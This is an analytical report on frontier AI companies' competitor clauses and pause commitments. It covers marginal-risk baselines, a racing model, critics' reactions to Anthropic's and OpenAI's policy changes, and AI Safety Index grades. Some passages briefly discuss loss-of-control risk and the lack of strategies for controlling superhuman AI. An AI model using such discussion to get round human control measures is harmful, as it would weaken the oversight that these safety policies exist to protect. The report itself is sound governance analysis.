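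The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with competitor clauses, warned of this "risk creep" in June 2025. It said small increases in risk could compound across many models, and that irresponsible actors could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing risky models.

In a workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) argue that when developers use a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, each new model can look safe while total risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers were inconsistent in whether they used this baseline or a fixed "pre-AI" one. They recommended that developers specify their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

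Total risk grows faster if a company defines a "small" increase as a percentage of existing risk. A 10% allowance, used in full for twelve releases, more than triples the total (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), because each increase raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

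A single developer could also split one large step into several small ones. An upgrade that adds 0.05 points would fail a limit of 0.01, but five successive upgrades of 0.01 would each pass. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that a limit on the rate of increase could prevent this, though its author had not seen anyone propose one.

Work from 2026 repeats these concerns without adding measurements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise across the industry undetected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that intolerable risks could gradually come to seem normal. Both cite Alaga and Chen, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Once companies use such baselines, individual increases in risk necessarily add up, but the size of those increases so far is unknown.

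### What one company's restraint achieves

Defenders of the clauses can accept much of this and still object that strict safeguards at one company accomplish little while others are careless. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors are less strict and might be unsustainable without common standards. It also says that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a baseline frozen in 2023 would not reflect those changes. Anthropic goes further, making a collective action argument that a careful company that stops may leave AI development to worse ones.

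An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the first part of this objection some support. In the model, three identical AI companies choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize. With illustrative numbers, the companies race through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

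If only one company slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and total risk falls much less than under a rule that bound every company. Companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to go at that pace, because each would gain by speeding up again.

The same model also gives a reason to distrust each company's judgement. Gan calculates that a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it cuts risk about 33 times as much as the common rule would require. Part of this gap arises because the company ignores the two-thirds of the harm that falls on its rivals, but most of it comes from the company's wish to win the prize. A company can therefore sincerely conclude that restraint is not worthwhile even when the industry as a whole would benefit from it.

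Gan's model concerns the speed of research, and its results may not apply to filters and security. Because the companies in it are identical, it also cannot test whether restraint lets a more dangerous company take the lead. The claim that it does depends on the careful company being safer in practice. If that company lowers its safeguards to keep up, its lead becomes less valuable.

The objection is stronger for a pause than for an individual safeguard. A company that paused for a year could lose its position, and with it some influence over laws and industry practice. A filter against requests for weapon recipes uses computing power and annoys some legitimate users, but it is unlikely to decide who leads the field. Expensive security and long safety tests fall in between. An argument against pausing unilaterally therefore does not automatically justify removing a filter that already works.

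Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Williams and colleagues suggest that careful companies may attract customers and staff, prepare themselves for regulation and protect their reputations if something goes wrong. Lowering a safeguard may increase a company's legal liability, because the company has already shown that it recognised the risk.

They compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each owner could say the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

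### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence on misuse would be the share of attackers who would switch to the rival's model. Researchers could approximate it with an experiment in which one group can use any existing AI model and another can also use the company's model without safeguards. Participants would have to find and set up the tools themselves, because real attackers may not know about the best rival model or be able to run it. If both groups did equally well, the clauses would look much more reasonable, at least for that task.

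The results would then need converting into risk. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises one attempt by Luca Righetti. He considered AI that enabled an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. He estimated that this might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The experts and forecasters who reviewed this gave similar median estimates but were very uncertain. A company that called its added risk "small" could at least show a similar calculation.

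Companies would learn more about rivals' capabilities and safeguards from direct access than from public documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, so some cooperation is possible. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. If the companies shared the audit results, they could use them to compare capabilities and safeguards. The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

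The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers commit to standards as strict as the current "ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this possible. That baseline could mean the best current practice or typical practice. If it means typical practice, every company could lower its standards as the typical standard fell and still keep its promise.

For loss of control, the main question is how closely the causes of failure are linked across companies. If models from different developers fail the same tests for the same reasons, that would suggest an additional developer adds little risk, whereas unrelated failures would support adding the risks together. Neither result would show whether several uncontrolled models would make each other more dangerous.

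The claim about losing the lead would be easier to assess if companies published how much time and money each safeguard took, and what competitors did in the meantime. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November 2026, may offer a small test. If competitors used the time to take customers or pull ahead, that would support the case for common rules. If they also delayed releases, that would suggest companies are more likely to follow a rival's restraint than the clauses imply.

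To detect accumulation, someone would have to estimate the industry's total risk regularly against a fixed baseline. Williams and colleagues promised further briefs on what companies and governments could do, but none appears to have followed by December 2026.

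## How did researchers, watchdogs and commentators judge the clauses?

Most people who commented on the competitor clauses thought they weakened safety, but none of the main critics argued that they broke the Seoul commitments. In April 2025, critics of OpenAI's clause mostly warned of a race to the bottom. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, critics mostly accused it of breaking its own promises, although some of them also thought the old policy was unworkable.

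### OpenAI's clause, April 2025

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune the day after OpenAI published the new version. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was talking about the industry's race to build human-level AI and did not discuss the clause in detail. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions, and that OpenAI was gradually eroding its earlier promises. Neither man mentioned the Seoul commitments.

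OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival was meant to answer the charge of a race to the bottom. Goldman and Kahn quoted OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements but left out all five conditions, so the clause looked looser to their readers than it was. The conditions only partly answer Marcus's criticism, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

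Other complaints in the article concerned different changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, though he was "overall happy" to see an update. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were changing their standards to give risks less priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

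Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examined the clause more closely and was more sympathetic. He could see why a company would want it, and thought it might create good incentives if everyone agreed on what counted as dangerous. A company that released a reckless model would know that its competitors could follow, so it would gain less from going first. He also liked OpenAI's promise to publicly admit any adjustment.

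He wanted stricter wording, though, that would require OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival was doing wrong. To stop two companies from each calling the other reckless, he suggested that a trusted third party confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and that its safeguards included all of the rival's and more. He warned that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse when it did not apply, especially if the rival was well behind. These arguments did not address the Seoul commitments.

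### A paper that graded OpenAI's promises

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, September 2025) gave the harshest academic verdict. It uses the idea of an affordance, which is what an object makes possible, easy or difficult for its user. For example, a speed bump encourages drivers to slow down, while a locked gate prevents them from entering.

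Coggins and colleagues applied this idea to a policy document. They selected passages that gave powers or duties to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, and judged how strongly each passage pushed them towards reducing risk. A passage could allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse something. They used "demand" and "refuse" only for effects that nobody can work around.

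For example, they judged that because the leadership can decide without the advisory group, the chief executive can bypass its recommendations and the group cannot block him. They judged that the framework only asks the board to use its power to reverse his decisions. They found that it does not require anyone to take any safety measure. They also compared it with a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk, and found that OpenAI prioritised testing in only three.

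They read the competitor clause as encouraging OpenAI to tolerate more dangerous releases if certain criteria are met. In their view, this supports the prediction that AI companies will race to the bottom without outside regulation. They mention the Seoul commitments only as background, one of several moves that may be meant to avoid such regulation.

The paper is right that no part of the framework forces OpenAI's chief executive to accept a safety recommendation. But its main conclusion follows partly from its method. One reason Coggins and colleagues give for finding no demands is that the framework is only a PDF file, which is true of any voluntary policy, however strict. They apply this reasoning inconsistently, since they apparently accept that the same file can refuse the advisory group a veto. Their tables also omit OpenAI's promise to halt development of Critical models, which is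 the strongest candidate for a demand.

### GovAI's second thoughts about Anthropic

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first. They were particularly concerned about the loss of the pause commitment, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the new policy more closely. They compared it with Anthropic's earlier policy and considered its likely effect on safety, but did not discuss the Seoul commitments.

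They considered three options for Anthropic:

- It could keep the pause commitment and really pause when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It would then fall behind other developers and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research.
- It could keep the commitment and use its exception for careless rivals when the time came. It would then have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if that was untrue.
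- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to drop the commitment openly and be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow.

Their case against using the exception is persuasive, but dropping the commitment does not fully remove the incentive they describe. Anthropic can still cite marginal risk as a reason to go ahead, and it still benefits if that risk looks small. It now has to publish more of the comparison and, in some cases, get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is an improvement. The three options also leave out keeping the pause commitment and tightening the exception, for example by letting an outsider judge whether the rival was really careless.

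Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made stronger commitments without giving up much. It could have promised minimum staffing or funding for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain capability. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it.

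Their greatest worry about the rest of the industry was that other companies would copy the retreat. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken their promises, particularly on pausing deployment, without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Meta removed "Stop" from its framework six weeks later, which fits their prediction but does not show that Meta was following Anthropic.

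Karnofsky replied to this worry by arguing that no leading AI company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so little is lost if companies admit it. Williams and Freund partly agreed, since they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would not cause the same reaction. If Karnofsky is right, the stopping pledge that twenty companies signed in the Seoul commitments was never very credible.

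### Painter's warning about gradual danger

Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, reviewed an early draft of Anthropic's new policy and gave TIME a mixed assessment. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he said the change showed that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with what models can do. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps that outsiders can check. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that he also feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, development could stop if a model crossed a threshold. Without that trigger, danger might increase gradually and never cause alarm.

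Painter was concerned about safety in general, and in his published remarks he accused nobody of breaking a promise. Anthropic answers that the old thresholds did not work as alarms either, because its tests gave such unclear results. That is a fair description of the biological tests, but a company that publishes a long report every few months may still find it easier to accept slightly more risk each time than one that has to decide whether it has crossed a line.

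### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of 1 April 2026, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But he argued that people had relied on them, and that breaking them would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He expects "you should see the other guy" to become an excuse for almost any risk. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a step in that direction, but it is probably too short to meet his condition.

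Outsiders had often understood Anthropic's old policy as a firm promise. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, the institute's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, described it as a pledge to stop building AI tools if Anthropic believed it could no longer control them. TIME reported that the policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without adequate safeguards. Neither description includes an exception for careless rivals.

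#### What staff had told people

The fiercest argument was on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He had often questioned Anthropic's plan to protect its models from state-backed hackers, which he considered unachievable. He said employees replied that the company was on track and was ready to pause if it failed.

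Habryka's main public evidence was a reply by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, to a critic who had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger said the conditions were "very clear", quoted the company's commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and called such criticism lazy. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this question, and its estimate fell to about 0% after the rewrite.

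Hubinger answered that he had only been explaining the policy as it stood, not promising that it would never change. He added that these policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic announced its change before releasing a model that the old policy would have stopped. But it explains why people felt misled. The critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and Hubinger had described a policy that the company could change.

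Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans based on those promises. Most of Habryka's evidence comes from private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Habryka exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he considered clear and consistent over the years.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, thought the Hubinger quotation was a poor example but conceded that much of the original policy, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those responsible.

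Thomas was responding to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who had argued that Anthropic used the apparent firmness of its promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but denied that it was meant to hold off regulation. He said Anthropic had hoped to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

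#### Was the exception always there?

Anthropic's strongest defence is that the policy never promised an unconditional pause. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had always included language about abandoning key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The people who designed these policies had also discussed such exceptions openly. In an earlier paper on such commitments, Karnofsky suggested that companies include "escape clauses" for when a less careful developer was about to build a more capable model. Williams and Freund accept much of this defence but note that Anthropic had put the exception in a footnote and did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

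This defence is weaker because the exception changed. Anthropic's first policy limited it to an extreme emergency with a global catastrophe imminent, so people who relied on the promise in 2023 could not have known about the much broader version of October 2024. The first policy also contained a warning against reasoning from marginal risk. A LessWrong user called aysja quoted its statement that catastrophic risk from other companies' models does not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose one.

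Readers could also see the 2026 changes more easily than the 2024 ones. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, reports that Anthropic published a marked-up copy for every revision from version 2.2 onward, including the 2026 rewrite but not the 2024 revision.

Zhu compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own explanations of what had changed. Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. These figures are approximate because a language model did the initial coding, no other person coded the changes independently, and Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings. The figures also leave out Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, because its marked-up copy showed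 every edit.

Anthropic's promise already had an exception in 2024, but the new policy allows more than that exception did. The exception applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, even if doing so adds more than a little risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also defended the change, telling TIME that it was not a U-turn and that if competitors were all transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replied that being as responsible as the least responsible major rival is no comfort. This is a reasonable criticism of the promise to delay, which lapses if one competitor is careless, but it overlooks the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic has said it will keep whatever its rivals do.

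Both sides were arguing about Anthropic's own documents, which contained an exception. The Seoul text has no exception for careless competitors, so this defence would not have worked against a critic who cited paragraph IV. Habryka wrote that "no company or country signed on to if-then commitments", which is wrong if taken literally, because the stopping pledge is an if-then commitment and Anthropic had signed it.

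Habryka and Anthropic disagreed less about what the company should do next. He thought the old policy was obviously unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be accountable for having made the promise. That is the fairest judgement on the evidence so far, because Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and gave its reasons, but had benefited from letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

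### The governments that announced the pledge

Neither the UK government nor its AI Security Institute appears to have commented publicly on the competitor clauses or on Anthropic's rewrite. It is less clear whether the South Korean government has. The UK government's 2024 announcement summarised the stopping pledge as applying "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", and mentioned no exception based on what rivals do.

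The closest thing to an official response came on 7 July 2025, when the junior technology minister Feryal Clark answered two written questions in parliament. One was about what the government was doing to make signatories honour the Seoul commitments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The other was about whether Google had complied with them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark replied to both that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. Neither question mentioned competitor clauses, although Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published them by then. The institute may have discussed the clauses with the companies in private.

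In September 2026 a House of Commons committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after an incident involving OpenAI. The question was about voluntary commitments in general, not about whether a company may relax its own because of a rival.

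## How did rating organisations score the change?

Scores in the AI Safety Index, a regular rating of AI companies' safety practices, barely changed when leading companies weakened their promises to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the same grade as in December 2025, although Anthropic had dropped its general pause commitment in between. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went up. The institute's reviewers sharply criticised the retreat in their comments. Much of the difference between the comments and the grades comes from the way the institute combines many judgements into one grade.

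### How the index works

The institute published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. The latest edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which are practices such as protecting whistleblowers or letting outsiders test a model before release. The indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

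Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies, each only in the domains that matched their expertise, using written descriptions of each letter grade. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat the loss of a pause commitment as decisive while another could give it little weight.

The institute converts the letter grades into numbers. A B is worth 3.0 and a C 2.0, while a plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall grade. It keeps individual grades confidential and does not publish how many reviewers graded each domain.

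The Safety Frameworks domain has four indicators: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who makes and checks the decisions. SaferAI devised these indicators for its own ratings and shared its evidence with the institute, whose reviewers scored the companies.

### The grades

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades with its December 2025 grades. The institute published no numerical scores for individual domains in 2026.

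| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.62) | C- |

The 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The table is probably right. The institute seems to award a grade only when a score reaches that grade's numerical value, which is 2.3 for a C+. In December, it gave Google DeepMind a C for a score of 2.28 in another domain. OpenAI's grade therefore dropped because its score fell by 0.03, which is too small a change to be meaningful.

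Of the other five companies, xAI received a D for its framework, which has no competitor provision. The remaining four have no framework of their own and received a D- or an F. The reviewers thus gave much more credit for a detailed framework with exceptions than for having no framework.

### Did grades move when the clauses appeared?

The first competitor clauses had no visible effect on the Future of Life Institute's index. The December 2025 edition covered evidence up to 8 November 2025, by which time Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published theirs. In their comments on safety frameworks, the institute's reviewers criticised vague thresholds, narrow coverage of risks and the concentration of authority in senior management, but did not mention the clauses. The closest they came was a remark that Meta's trigger for safeguards was set too high. They did not explain the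 remark, but it may refer to Meta's "uniquely enable" test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places they had held in July 2025.

Three of the four companies revised their frameworks before the July 2026 edition. Anthropic and Meta weakened their language on stopping, and both received better grades for their frameworks. Google DeepMind's grade fell. OpenAI had not changed its framework and kept its C+, even though a reviewer now noticed the competitor clause that had been there since April 2025.

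Google DeepMind's fall in the ratings looks at first like a penalty for dropping its promise to pause. In an appendix, the Future of Life Institute traced how the wording changed. In May 2024 the company wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so. The institute found no such commitment in the September 2025 and April 2026 versions of the company's framework.

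But the September version was already out when the December reviewers praised it for covering more risks and gave Google DeepMind a C+, so the promise was gone before the grade fell. The 2026 reviewers may have been late to notice this, or may have given more weight to other complaints, such as the lack of any audit and uncertainty about who can halt a release.

The panel also changed, with two of the eight December reviewers leaving and one new reviewer joining. Without the individual grades, nobody outside the institute can tell whether Google DeepMind's grade fell, or Anthropic's rose, because reviewers changed their minds or because the panel had different members.

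### What the reviewers said about competitor conditions

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported as one of its main findings that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. The summary quotes reviewers who called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

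In its detailed comments, the institute attributes the second phrase to only one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic's retreat and the damage it had done to safety frameworks in general. The reviewer's concern resembles Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would copy Anthropic. The institute does not say how many of the seven reviewers agreed.

Reviewers also wrote that "all the developers" need not apply their rules strictly if competitors do not follow similar practices. The institute concluded that this encourages a collective race to the bottom. The criticism is fair for Google DeepMind's February 2025 sentence and for much of Anthropic's current policy, but it is too broad for the industry as a whole. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it cites, and Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections whatever others do.

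The institute then urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". It gave OpenAI and Meta no such advice, although it had named all four companies in the finding. Instead, it advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group and make its thresholds measurable, and Meta to introduce audits and protect whistleblowers better. The institute may have treated OpenAI differently because OpenAI's framework still contains a promise to halt the development of Critical models. Its advice to Meta is harder to explain, because the institute itself noted in an appendix that Meta had replaced its only "hard halt" commitment.

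In its conclusion, the institute reported the panel's view that the promise to pause should be a red line that does not depend on competitors. The panel thus rejected the reasoning behind all the clauses, but the institute did not answer Anthropic's collective action argument.

The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index also includes comments from two reviewers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than the frameworks do. Anthropic's policy allows the company to proceed while acknowledging a high risk, but does not set out a plan to do so. David Krueger of the University of Montreal welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated pause, but said they were still not telling people how urgent the risk was.

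These offers to pause also depend on what competitors do. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. None of the companies promised to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute points out that the offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

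### How Anthropic kept its C+

Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, but this hides larger movements in the individual domains.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B (3.18) | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ (2.43) | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| Existential Safety | D (1.22) | D+ |
| Governance and Accountability | B- (2.82) | B |
| Information Sharing | A- (3.74) | B+ |

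Anthropic's scores fell in two domains and rose in four. The largest drop was in Risk Assessment, which covers how a company tests its models and is mostly unrelated to pausing.

Even a severe penalty for dropping the pause commitment would have had little effect on the overall grade, because Safety Frameworks is only one of six domains. Lowering Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, from B- to C-, would have cut the overall score by a sixth of a point, or about 0.17, to 2.49, which is still a C+. To lower the overall grade to a C, the panel would have had to cut the framework grade by more than two full letters, to a D- or an F.

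Averaging also dilutes strong opinions. Suppose five reviewers graded the domain and one of them gave it a D instead of a B because of the retreat. The domain score would fall by 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 and the overall score by less than 0.07.

This arithmetic explains why the overall grade held up. The framework grade rose partly because of the grading scale. A grade of B requires a "robust framework" that covers the main risks with defined thresholds and oversight, while a C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. None of the grade descriptions mentions a duty to stop or whether a company's promises last. Anthropic's new policy added several things that this scale rewards, including regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of some of them. Reviewers called the framework the most detailed of all.

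Besides the Responsible Scaling Policy, the institute's evidence for Anthropic included the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, a document from early 2026 that describes how Anthropic meets Californian and European rules. This framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out, and defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, while its voluntary promises became weaker.

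The institute included the history of each company's pause promises in its evidence for the Existential Safety domain. Anthropic's grade rose in this domain too, as did OpenAI's. Reviewers thought that no company had an explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than humans, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The best grade in the domain was a D+, so retreating from a promise could not lower a company's grade by much.

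### What the index records about the Seoul commitments

One of the 37 indicators, among the ten under Information Sharing, concerns the Seoul commitments. The institute recorded whether each company had signed them, whether it had published a safety framework, and how far it had put that framework into practice. For several companies, the last entry came from the company's own survey answer or could be compared with it.

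| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Status in the index | Company's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published and substantially implemented | The same |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | Fully implemented |
| Meta | Yes | Published and substantially implemented | The same |
| xAI | Yes | Published, implementation in progress | No answer |
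| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | Not published yet |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not published | No answer |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No | None | No answer |

The institute did not explain why it rated Google DeepMind lower than the company rated itself.

This indicator measures how far a company has implemented its current framework, not whether it keeps the stopping pledge. A company that removes a duty to stop has less to implement, so its status could improve. In 2025 the institute was unsure how far Meta had implemented its framework. Meta then answered the 2026 survey, and its status became "substantially implemented" in the same edition where the institute recorded the removal of "Stop".

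Reviewers could find a summary of the pledge (paragraph IV) in the evidence on Risk Treatment, the part of the Safety Frameworks domain that deals with safeguards. The institute put the summary in the column for Mistral AI, as a reference point for a company with no framework of its own. It did not put the pledge beside the entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, where a reader could have compared it with them.

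The same evidence describes the competitor provisions unevenly:

- Anthropic's entry is fairly complete. It covers the gap between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry, the use of marginal risk, and the extra approval this can require.
- OpenAI's entry merges two provisions. It attaches the conditions of the competitor clause to the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review of other companies' deployments, where they do not apply. It also omits the condition that OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
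- Google DeepMind's entry does not mention rivals, although the company's framework does.
- Meta's entry does not mention rivals either. The "uniquely enable" test appears elsewhere in the evidence, as part of Meta's definition of a critical model.

A reviewer who relied on these sheets would have had a good account of Anthropic's provisions, a flattering account of OpenAI's and almost no information on Google DeepMind's current ones. The reviewers were free to read the frameworks themselves, but the institute does not say whether they did.

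The Midas Project's early 2025 grades came closer to measuring companies against the Seoul text because they covered each component of the pledge. But they predate OpenAI's clause and the 2026 rewrites, and they mostly measured whether companies had published what they promised.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues used a more mechanical method in their 2025 study for SaferAI. They scored twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into the same four groups that the Future of Life Institute uses. The frameworks scored low, from 8% to 35%. The researchers estimated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks.

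The most common omissions included quantitative limits on acceptable risk and capability thresholds at which a company would pause development. The older frameworks do not appear to have been strict. When SaferAI scored Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all three still promised to stop in some circumstances, but the highest score was only about a third of the maximum.

The study offers little evidence about competitor clauses beyond its warning about a collective weakening of standards, because with 65 criteria a single clause is unlikely to change a company's total much. It also predates Anthropic's and Meta's rewrites, so it cannot show how much dropping their promises lowered their scores.

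SaferAI's results also provide only limited confirmation of the institute's, because the two organisations use the same four categories and some of the same evidence. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have overlooked it too.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

Ratings are most reliable on questions that a careful reader can settle from public documents, such as whether a company has a framework, who can overrule its safety advisers, and whether a sentence about pausing has been removed. The institute's record of how Google DeepMind's wording changed is useful because anyone can check it and it does not depend on the grades.

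The ratings are much weaker at showing whether a company keeps its promises. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also cannot examine how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. Such an index could therefore miss a company that quietly lowered its safeguards or released a model above its threshold.

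The grades are also becoming dated. The institute graded Anthropic on version 3.2 of its policy, which the company has since amended twice. It also assigned the grades before the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic each reported crossing one of its highest thresholds.

The institute's politics are another reason for caution. It campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, so it has an interest in publicising broken promises to pause. It also chose the reviewers, wrote the evidence they read and selected the quotations. Some of that evidence is opinionated, such as the remark that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race".

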